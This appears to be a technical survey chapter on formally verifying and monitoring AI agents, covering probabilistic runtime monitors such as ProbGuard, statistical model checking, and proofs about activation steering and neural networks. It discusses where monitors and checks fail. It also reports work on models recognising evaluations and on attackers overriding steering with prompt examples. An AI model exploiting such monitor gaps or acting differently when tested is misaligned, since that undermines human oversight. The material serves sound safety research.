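### Agents that see only the current state

The tree grows because each new token creates a new text. If the agent instead receives a fresh prompt at every step that describes only the current state of the environment, two runs that reach the same state lead to the same prompt. The engineer can then merge the runs.

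*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool for verifying language models that choose actions in small simulated environments. The tool starts with a Markov decision process that describes the environment. It asks the language model for an action in the starting state, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state, so it needs only one query per reachable state. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, which may contain loops, and the tool passes it to Storm.

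In one environment, the agent has to cross a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. On each move, it slips sideways with a probability of two thirds. Four of the five small models tested fell into a hole with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral-7B, never fell in. But it never reached the goal either, since its chain had only four reachable states and any route to the goal passes through at least seven squares.

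These chains cut no tokens, so the results are exact under four conditions:

- The language model always gives the same reply to the same prompt.
- The prompt contains nothing about the past except what is in the current state.
- The environment is finite, and its model is correct.
- The deployed system turns replies into actions in the same way, including replies that name no valid action.

Even then, Storm's calculation has a small numerical error, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out. Gross and colleagues meet the condition on replies by fixing the random seed. If the deployed system uses a different seed, the same model may choose other actions, and the proof no longer applies.

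The number of queries is small, but each one can be slow. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake, while the other models took seconds. In a simulated stock market, Llama 3.2 reached 691 states, and the tool needed 11 minutes to calculate that the chance of bankruptcy was 15%.

An office agent could work the same way. If each prompt contained only the bits *read*, *approved* and *violation*, the gated system would need just four queries. But the agent would have no access to its earlier messages or the content of the record, which most office tasks require. Adding the conversation to the prompt would make every different conversation a separate state again.

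## Models and estimates learned from recorded runs

When runs are long or the token probabilities are unavailable, an engineer can still record the agent at work and count what happens. The engineer can then use the counts to set the probabilities in a small Markov chain or to estimate the risk directly. Neither approach depends on the size of the network, but the results hold only with a certain statistical confidence and only for runs like the recorded ones.

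### Counting steps between a few states

Some violations build up from actions that are harmless on their own. For example, a household robot may put a metal fork in a microwave and, two steps later, switch the microwave on. A gate that checks one action at a time detects no violation until the last step. In *Pro²Guard* (since renamed *ProbGuard*), Wang and Sun (2025) propose a monitor that estimates the chance of a violation later in the run and intervenes when that chance is too high. In their microwave example, the estimated risk rises from 4% at the start to 34% once the fork is inside.

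Another of their rules forbids the robot to leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. ProbGuard takes three yes/no questions, called predicates, from this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The answers turn each recorded moment into three bits, much like those of the office agent, so there are at most eight states. This method is called predicate abstraction.

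The software then counts the recorded steps between states. Suppose *cooking* means the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, *away* means the stove is on and the robot has left but is still within the time limit, and *off* means the stove is off and the danger is over. The counts in the table are invented.

| Step | Recorded | Share of steps | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cooking* to *off* | 23 of 28 | 0.82 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
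| *cooking* to *away* | 5 of 28 | 0.18 | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| *away* to *cooking* | 17 of 18 | 0.94 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| *away* to *violation* | 1 of 18 | 0.06 | 2/20 = 0.10 |

The last column uses Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every possible step. If the records contain n steps out of a state with k possible successors, and m of those steps lead to a particular successor, the estimated probability of that successor is (m + 1)/(n + k). Without smoothing, a possible step that is missing from the records would get probability 0. The engineer specifies which steps are possible and excludes the step from *cooking* straight to *violation*, so its probability stays at 0.

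Let c be the chance of an eventual violation from *cooking* and a the chance from *away*:

- c = 0.20 · a
- a = 0.10 + 0.90 · c

The solution is a = 0.10/0.82, or 12.2%, and c = 2.4%. ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it intervenes in *away*, where this chance is 0.878, but not in *cooking*, where it is 0.976. Because there are so few records, adding 1 to each count changes the decision in *away*. The unsmoothed shares would give 0.933 there, and the monitor would not intervene.

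ProbGuard uses PRISM for the calculation, which takes about 430 milliseconds. Because the chain doesn't change during a run, the software can calculate the value for every state in advance and look it up, which takes less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states. If the value is below the threshold, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current state, and the risky step with its probability. After a warning, the agent can still choose its next action.

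Some rules also set a deadline. For example, a car must start within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. For such rules, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state and requires that it never runs out.

### Tests in simulated homes and traffic

In the household tests, GPT-4o mini controlled a simulated robot. Wang and Sun recorded 30 runs for each task to learn a chain, then measured how often the agent violated a rule and how often it completed its task.

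| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halting | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halting | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halting | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halting | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Halting at 0.9 prevented the most unsafe runs, 38 per 100, but reduced the number of completed tasks by 49. The warning prevented about 27 unsafe runs per 100 and reduced completed tasks by about 12. Halting at 0.3 left a similar share of tasks completed as the warning did, but twice as many unsafe runs.

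The chains came from recordings of the same tasks, so these figures don't show how well the monitor would work on tasks that weren't recorded.

The driving tests used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. The researchers measured how far in advance the alarm came in seven scenarios that ended in a violation. They measured false alarms on safe runs from six other situations, such as pedestrian crossings and lane changes.

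| Threshold | Average warning time, by scenario | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The alarm came before the violation in all seven scenarios at every threshold. At 0.7, however, the monitor also flagged every safe run, so it was no better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones than an alarm that is always on. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, comes from this setting. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, but in two scenarios the warning came 0.34 seconds or less before the violation, too late for most interventions to help.

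### How many runs the guarantee needs

A chain learned from records is an estimate of the true one. Wang and Sun give a "probably approximately correct" sampling guarantee. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chance of staying safe in the learned chain differs from the true chance by at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learned chance is within ten percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence.

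Small errors in single steps can add up to a large error over a whole run. The ungated office agent obtained approval with probability 0.08 per step and sent a forbidden message with probability 0.02, for a total risk of 20%. If the second probability is estimated from the records as 0.03, the estimated risk is 0.03/0.11, or 27%. An agent that is a hundred times slower, with probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002, also has a true risk of 20%, but the same error of 0.01 raises its estimated risk to 0.0102/0.011, or 93%.

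The conditioning number B limits this amplification, so the error in the overall risk is at most B times the largest error in a single step. The proof therefore requires enough visits to each state to bring every step's error down to ε/B, and the number of visits required grows with the square of B. The proof also divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the states.

For the household agents, B was between 1 and 481, and the guarantee would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For the cars, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because the probability that a car stays in the same state from one moment to the next is usually above 99.9%. No realistic number of runs would satisfy the bound. Wang and Sun therefore stopped using smoothing for the cars and used a weaker guarantee that covers only the property in question and needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

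Wang and Sun used 30 runs in their experiments to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, but this means that the guarantee applies to none of the chains in the experiments. Thirty runs also easily miss rare events. If a particular violation happens in 2% of runs, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 contains it, and the risk computed from a chain without smoothing would then be 0.

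Even with enough runs, a margin of ten percentage points is too wide for the strictest threshold. To ensure that the true chance of staying safe is at least 0.9, the monitor would have to require a learned value of 1.0 and would then intervene whenever there was any risk.

### One state for two situations

Recording more runs does not correct a badly chosen set of states. Suppose that in half of the recorded visits to *cooking*, the robot has finished and is about to turn off the stove, and the risk is 0%. In the other half, it still needs an ingredient from the cellar, and the risk is 20%. The three bits are the same in both situations, so the chain gives *cooking* the average risk of 10%. A monitor that intervenes above 15% therefore misses the dangerous case. If the engineer lowers the limit to 5%, the monitor intervenes in both cases, and half of its interventions are unnecessary.

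The merged state breaks the Markov property, because the next step depends on more than the current state. In the terms used earlier, the two situations are not lumpable. The proof of the sampling guarantee assumes that the real agent follows a Markov chain over the same few states. A million runs would bring the estimate for *cooking* very close to 10%, which is still wrong for both situations. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors from an inadequate abstraction.

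Such errors are easy to overlook because the overall failure rate can look right. If all recorded runs begin in the same state and continue to their end, the unsmoothed chain's risk at the start equals the share of recorded runs that failed, however poor the choice of states. The chain moves from each state to the next in the same proportions as the recorded runs, so it reproduces the average number of visits to every state, including *violation*. The error appears only in the middle of a run, where the monitor has to decide.

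One way to find a missing bit is to divide the records by a fact that the current bits omit, such as whether the robot still needs an ingredient, and compare the failure rates. If the rates differ, that fact should become another bit. But each new bit can double the number of states, which leaves fewer recorded visits to each one.

### Changes caused by the intervention itself

ProbGuard's chain models an agent running without a monitor. It can therefore indicate when to intervene, but not necessarily what effect the intervention will have.

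The engineer can work out the effect of halting from the chain by adding a *stopped* state and sending every run there as soon as it enters a state whose risk is too high. With a threshold of 0.9, all the other states had a risk of at most 10% before the change, and stopping some of the runs can only reduce it, so the total risk in the model is at most 10%. The measured rates of unsafe runs, from 2.60% at a threshold of 0.9 to 29.17% at 0.3, are all within the corresponding limits of 10% to 70%. This is a weak test because even the unmonitored agent's rate of 40.63% is within the limits for the two loosest thresholds.

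The calculation also assumes that halting is harmless, but if the robot stops in the hallway with the stove on, the time limit will still run out.

A warning is harder to model because the old chain contains no information about how the agent responds to warnings. The engineer would have to record new runs with the warnings in place and learn a second chain from them. The evidence that warnings help therefore comes from the experiment, in which unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, rather than from the model checking. Dantas and colleagues cite this reduction when they describe runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. They add that these monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

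The intervention also affects later records. A successful monitor prevents violations, so the new runs contain few of them. An engineer who learned a new chain from these runs and treated it as a model of the agent alone would underestimate the risk and might conclude that the monitor was unnecessary.

### Updating the model during use

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it afterwards. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a tool that updates its model after each recorded step and regularly checks it with Storm. The model is a Markov decision process. For example, the agent may choose to run a test suite, and the tests then pass, fail or time out.

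The example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs in programs. Its states include "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Storm uses the model to calculate the highest possible probability of a successful fix and the lowest expected number of steps to completion. If the expected number of steps is very high, the agent is probably repeating steps without making progress, and the software can stop it.

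These figures describe the best case. Storm calculates the highest probability of success as if the agent always picked the best available action, which the real agent may rarely do. An agent that usually repeats a useless search can still have a high calculated probability. Predicting what the agent will do would require the model to also include how often it picks each action.

Updating the estimates helps when the agent changes, such as after a switch to a new network. But the old records then describe a different agent, and the estimates for the new one are at first based on few runs. AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Developers have to define the states by hand, and Koohestani reports no measurements of whether the tool makes agents safer.

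### Learned states with an error bound

In both tools, people choose the states or the rule determines them. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) instead trains a neural network to find the states, and measures how far the resulting model departs from the real system. The method starts with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The network encodes each situation as a string of 9 to 16 bits. Training also produces the probabilities of moving from one code to another, and a "distilled" policy, a simpler agent that imitates the original but chooses its actions using the codes.

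The error measure is the transition loss L. For each step, it compares the model's probabilities for the next code with the true ones and takes the largest difference for any set of codes. L is the average of these differences over the situations that the distilled policy encounters. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the model's figure for the chance of reaching a given kind of state is wrong by at most

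γL / (1 − γ)

on average. This concerns a discounted chance, in which an event after t steps counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. The formula adds up an error of at most L at every step, with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on.

In tests on five control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the estimated loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. If γ is 0.99, a loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8, which is useless because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. For a bound of 0.1, the loss would have to be about 0.001. The estimates exaggerate the true loss, though, because they count randomness as error. For example, a perfect model of a coin toss would get an estimated loss of 0.5.

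The same work also bounds the difference in risk between two situations with the same code, such as the robot with and without a missing ingredient. The bound is looser for situations that occur more rarely, including dangerous ones.

All these results apply to the distilled policy and don't cover the original network, as was also true of the simple program that served as a fallback for a pendulum controller. In the control tasks, the distilled policy eventually performed about as well as the original, so an engineer could deploy it instead. But a language-model agent could hardly do most office work if it had to choose its actions from only 16 bits of information.

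### Sampling the intervened system

An engineer who only needs to know how often violations occur doesn't need a chain. Statistical model checking runs the complete system many times, checks each run against the formula, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of a violation. The runs include the gate, warning or steering vector, so the estimate reflects the agent's response to it.

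Let p be the true probability of a violation and p̂ the share of k independent runs that contain one. Hoeffding's bound, which Okamoto had proved for this case in 1959, limits the probability that p̂ is too high by ε or more to e^(−2kε²). The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2kε²). To keep this below δ, the engineer needs

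k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. For an estimate within one percentage point, ε is 0.01, and 3.69/0.0002 gives about 18,400 runs (18,445 without rounding). An estimate within ten percentage points takes only 185 runs, because a margin ten times as wide needs a hundredth of the runs. With 30 runs, the margin is about 25 percentage points. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a network with a trillion parameters needs no more runs than the traffic light.

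The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of violations and is much narrower when violations are rare. The engineer needs about 37,000 runs without a violation to bring its upper limit down to 1 in 10,000.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends this interval and warns that many tools use methods with higher error rates than stated. One example is the Wald interval, the usual textbook formula. When a sample contains no violations, the Wald interval has zero width, as if the risk were certainly 0. If the true risk is 1%, about 60% of samples of 50 runs contain no violations. Another common mistake is to recalculate the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Because the width depends on the results so far, this can stop the sampling too often when those results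 are misleading.

Each sampled run must also show whether the property held. For "no violation within 100 steps", 100 steps are enough to tell. But even 10,000 safe steps can't establish "no violation ever", unless the run has reached a state from which no violation is possible. The method therefore works best for agents with a limit on the number of steps.

When runs include calls to a language model, the main obstacle is time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) reports a statistical check of a population simulation in which a language model controlled one member. The 20 runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. Each run called the model 61 times, and each call took about 7.3 seconds. Twenty runs were enough because the results varied little. At this speed, 18,445 runs would take about 95 days on one machine, although they could be split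 across many machines.

The estimate also applies only to the kinds of input in the sample. If the violation rate is 1% on ordinary requests, for example, it could still be higher under attack. The runs must also be independent, so an agent that carries memories from one task to the next must be reset before each run.

### Predicting the rest of a run

Statistical model checking gives one estimate for all runs together, but a monitor has to assess the run in progress. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make predictions about a single run without assuming the Markov property. The method trains any kind of predictor to continue a partial run, and uses a separate set of recorded runs to measure how large the predictor's errors tend to be.

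Suppose the robot must return to the stove within ten minutes, and its predicted return time leaves four minutes to spare. The engineer takes 99 recorded runs that the predictor was not trained on, calculates how much the predictor overestimated the spare time in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the current run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, so with a probability of at least 95% it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. If that recorded error is three minutes, the robot will return with at least one minute to spare at this confidence level. If it is five minutes, the robot could be a minute late, so the monitor should intervene.

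The method covers only rules with a time limit. The 95% is an average over all runs, so the predictions could be right in every run where the robot has all its ingredients and wrong in many of the runs where something is missing. Lindemann and colleagues point out that conformal prediction guarantees only this average, not the same coverage in each situation. The recorded runs must also match the current one, as with ProbGuard's chain. Once the monitor has issued a warning, the rest of the run no longer resembles recordings made without warnings, so the engineer needs new recordings for later predictions.

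## Interventions on a network's internal activations

Activation steering changes a network's internal activations, which none of the models described so far include. To prove that steering prevents a violation, the engineer needs either a finite model of the activations or a proof about the network itself.

### Adding a vector

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. Between two layers, a list of numbers represents the token and what the network has computed about it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write steering as

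new activation = v + m · d

where v is the old list, d is a direction (a fixed list of the same length) and m is the strength. To find a direction, engineers usually run the network on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. For example, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator.

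If the list has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it contains 65,536 bits, so a single layer at a single token position has up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Texts of a hundred tokens can produce only a tiny fraction of these states, because there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ such texts and the text determines the activations. But steering can move the network into states that no text produces, and tests on ordinary activations don't cover those.

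### A probe in place of a specification

The engineer wants to prove that the steered network refuses harmful requests. But a model checker must determine which basic facts hold in each state, and "refuses harmful requests" is not defined in terms of the 4,096 activations. Engineers therefore use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The probe that Heidari and colleagues use multiplies each activation by the matching number in d and adds the products, written a · d. A cutoff turns this score into a single bit, which a model checker can treat like the office agent's *read* bit.

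When the probe and the steering use the same direction, the check is circular. If d has length 1, the score after steering is (v + m · d) · d = v · d + m, so it rises by exactly m whatever the rest of the network does. A large enough m always pushes the score past the cutoff, so proving that it does establishes nothing about the network's answers.

Measurements also show that a probe can be a poor label for behaviour. Heidari and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the probe at the best layer ranked a test prompt above an ordinary one more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 then graded each answer from 0 to 3 on how clearly it showed that the model had recognised a test. The rank correlation between probe score and grade stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. This may be partly because at least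 93.9% of each model's answers received a 0, which left little variation to predict.

But steering along the same direction raised the average grade by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the four models tested. A direction can therefore influence behaviour even if a prompt's probe score barely predicts the answer.

### When a high-level account survives an intervention

The preservation theorem for merged states assumes that the abstract model includes every step of the real system, and a steered network takes steps that the original network doesn't. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a theory called causal abstraction for such cases. A high-level account of a network is valid for an intervention if two calculations give the same result for every input:

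- Change the activations, run the rest of the network, and translate the output into high-level terms.
- Translate the original activations into high-level terms, make the corresponding change there, and run the high-level model.

In symbols, h(N(I(a))) = M(J(h(a))), where a is the activation, h is the translation, I is the steering, J is the corresponding high-level change, N is the rest of the network and M is the rest of the high-level model.

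A network with two activations, x and y, shows how the condition can fail. Its output is unsafe whenever x + y exceeds 1. In all the training examples y happened to be 0.5, so the output was unsafe exactly when x exceeded 0.5, and a probe that reads only x classified every example correctly. The high-level model has one bit, *danger*, which is 1 when x exceeds 0.5, and its output is unsafe exactly when *danger* is 1. Steering sets x to 0, which corresponds to setting *danger* to 0. A new prompt then produces x = 0.8 and y = 1.2.

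| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 and 1.2 |
| x + y | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Real output | unsafe | **unsafe** |
| *danger* | 1 | 0 |
| Output of the high-level model | unsafe | **safe** |

A model checker would report that steering always works, because it does in the high-level model. More examples with y = 0.5 would not reveal the error. Setting x to 0 is also a realistic intervention, since one version of steering subtracts an activation's entire component along the chosen direction (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*).

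The engineer can repair the model by adding a bit that is 1 when y exceeds 1. With x at 0, this bit alone determines whether the output is unsafe, so the two calculations agree for every input. But a high-level model that is valid for one intervention strength can be wrong for another. For example, if steering subtracts 0.5 from x instead, the output is unsafe when the original x + y exceeds 1.5, and the two bits don't determine that.

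In a real network, the missing quantity could depend on any of the other 4,095 numbers. Directions can also overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Bartoszcze and colleagues review, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so changing one feature may change others. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.2, steering with strength 10 along one shifts the score along the other by 2.

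### Replacing parts of the network with readable ones

A richer high-level account could come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs activations from a small number of active "features", each labeled in plain language. Ladner and Alth​off (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these features are when a sentence's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. In the worst layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, replacing one word with a synonym gave an overlap of 0.27 between the 20 most active features before and after, so only eight or nine of the 20 stayed on the list. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, about two stayed. The four other models tested did better with single synonyms, with overlaps of 0.37 to 0.62 in their worst layers.

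GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym replacements, so the autoencoder isn't the only cause. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bounded the difference between the autoencoder's reconstruction and the real activations, using a region that contains the activations for many rewordings. Retraining the autoencoder for this purpose lowered the proven bound by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature stays active throughout the region. The region covers changes to the input, so a proof about steering would need a new region that contains the steered activations.

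In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) extracts a circuit, the part of a transformer responsible for one behaviour, and uses a solver to check claims about it, such as whether a particular connection is necessary. The answers are exact because the claims cover only a finite set of task inputs and selected output tokens. The results therefore don't establish what the circuit does on other texts.

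### Proofs about one forward pass

Other tools verify the real network's forward pass, which is one run from input to output, and need no high-level account of the network. The engineer supplies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and the tool tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample.

Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing the constants that a layer already adds, so these tools can treat the steered network like any other network. The engineer can also make the strength m an additional input and ask for a proof that covers every strength from 0 to 1.

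Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is based on SMT solving, a combination of logical search and arithmetic. It splits a ReLU unit into its two linear cases only when the proof requires it. Its main test was a set of 45 networks, each with 300 units, for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS X. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the field's 2026 annual competition, tools had 116 seconds per check (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

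The best tools in that competition combine bound propagation with case splits. For example, the small network from the discussion of induction computes y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the goal is to prove that y₁ − y₂ is never above 0.

- **Ranges:** As before, the ranges show only that the difference is at most 1, which is too weak.
- **Linear bounds:** For inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Therefore y₁ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Since y₂ equals x₁ + x₂, the difference is at most 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is never above 0.5. This is better but still too weak.
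- **Case split:** If x₂ is at least x₁, the difference is exactly −2x₁. Otherwise y₁ is 0 and the difference is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither is ever above 0, which completes the proof.

One split is enough here, but n units can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

In 2026, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's regular track. It proved the condition in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows some of the networks.

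| Network | Parameters | Region of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around the paraphrases of one sentence |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges for five measurements |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one pixel and the whole image |

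The transformers in this table are much simpler than those in use. Their designers used only two or three layers and a simpler form of normalisation to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the main experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, has about 100,000 times as many parameters. Memory also limits verification, because standard tools need the network's weights and the matrices for the bounds to fit on a single processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt methods from the training of large models to spread the weights and matrices over several processors.

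In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a certification method to GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. They tested whether an attention head, a component that weighs earlier tokens by relevance, still ranks the same token highest when the numbers representing the input change slightly. They used two first-layer heads that other researchers had found to detect repeated names. For changes of up to 0.0005, the method certified one head on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one prompt. At 0.002, it could certify neither.

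These regions are too small to contain a different text, because a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For deeper layers, the results depend on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they are weaker than a proof. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. An intensive search found no counterexamples in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may be stable too.

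Assume-guarantee reasoning could divide a large network into blocks, with each block guaranteeing that the activations it passes to the next stay within a box. Ladner and Althoff propose this for whole language models but haven't achieved it. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they can handle are about five times too small.

Verification also has theoretical limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given transformer encoder, which processes a complete text instead of writing one, produce a certain result. For the idealised encoders common in theoretical work, no algorithm can always answer this question. With fixed-width numbers, as on real computers, the question is decidable, but some versions of it are NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. These results concern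 the hardest cases and don't rule out proofs for particular networks and small regions.

### From one pass to a whole answer

An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. If a verifier proves that "ask" is the most likely next token throughout a region, software that uses greedy decoding will always pick "ask" there, and the next proof can start from the same region with "ask" appended to the text. But if the region allows two tokens, the next proof has to cover two texts, and the proofs branch like the token tree.

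If the software picks tokens at random, the branching starts immediately. The verifier could instead try to prove a limit on the probability of a forbidden token. If this probability is at most 0.1% in every pass, the total risk over 100 passes is at most 10%. But the limit would have to hold for every text the network might have written before each pass, while a single-pass proof covers only a small region around one text. Testing the texts one by one is impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the network needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible texts.

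Some networks carry a fixed-size internal state from token to token, which seems better suited to induction over steps. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) found that whether bounds survive many steps depends on the network's design. The experiments measured how much the representation of an earlier token may change before the proof about a later prediction fails. With simple ranges, this margin shrank to a thousandth or less of its original size over 128 tokens in two older designs, GRU and LSTM. A more precise method took 19 to 35 times as much computation at a distance of 1,024 tokens, yet it kept at least a tenth of its original margin on none of the GRU documents and 24% of the LSTM documents. Simple ranges did not fail this way in two other designs, where each number in the state evolves separately and the ranges therefore lose fewer relationships between numbers.

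### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

Even a complete proof may not apply to the deployed network, because verifiers usually treat its arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, which may differ between processors. In a common 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048, so (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) conclude that a verifier can correctly enclose the exact output and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. Every verifier they knew of had this problem. They expect that a practical solution will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations and known rounding rules, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation.

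The problem was known by 2020, when *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presented inputs that proved two verifiers wrong. More recent work, such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), addresses rounded arithmetic directly.

Rounding also complicates counterexamples. The competition used to accept counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the specification with no tolerance in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues note that the calculation in that environment is also rounded, so borderline cases may still give different results in other environments.

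A rounding difference matters most in a language model when two tokens are almost equally likely, because it can change which token greedy decoding picks. Every later pass then starts from a different text.

### Side effects of steering

The two-number example failed because the high-level model ignored y. In practice, steering also changes parts of the network's behaviour that the engineer wanted to leave alone.

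Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced one such effect to attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the words "not approved" have a score of 2 and a greeting has a score of 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. Steering that adds 3 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but adding 2 to only the greeting's score swaps them, so the head draws mostly on the greeting.

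In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention away from these tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it. Luo and colleagues link this shift to steered models' worse performance on reasoning and retrieval tasks.

Strong interventions can also stop a model from answering. Heidari and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength, and they excluded these from their averages. An empty response would pass a test that counts only violations, as would a gate that blocks everything.

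Small changes in strength can have large effects too. Bigelow and colleagues model each unit of steering strength as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds of a behaviour, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative. If the log-odds start at −4 and each unit adds 2, the probability is 2% without steering, 12% at strength 1, 50% at strength 2 and 88% at strength 3. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt also add to the log-odds, so a strength that suppresses it in short prompts may fail when an attacker supplies a hundred examples.

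The fitted model predicted the probabilities of yes/no answers with an average correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths it had not been fitted to. This is good evidence that a simple high-level account can capture the effect of steering in these tests. But causal abstraction requires agreement on every input, and a correlation doesn't limit the error for any particular prompt.

### What steering methods guarantee

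Some steering methods have exact guarantees, but these concern the activations or attention weights at the point of the edit.

| Method | What is certain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Add m · d, where d has length 1 | The score along d rises by exactly m | How later layers respond |
| Subtract the component along d | The score along d becomes 0 | Whether other directions contain the same information |
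| Change attention scores only by equal amounts | The head's attention weights stay the same | Nothing, because the steering has no effect |

The last row describes the exact condition that Luo and colleagues derive for steering through attention scores. Even an approximate version of it removed most of the steering effect. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of the vector that tend to move attention from important to unimportant tokens. It reduced the loss of performance on other tasks by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. SKOP estimates those parts from a sample of texts, so these measured results are not guaranteed to hold for a new text.

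A literature search in December 2026 found no model-checking result for activation steering in a large language model. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification of large models faces "severe scalability and specification challenges". They recommend verifying the interfaces and smaller components around the model instead.

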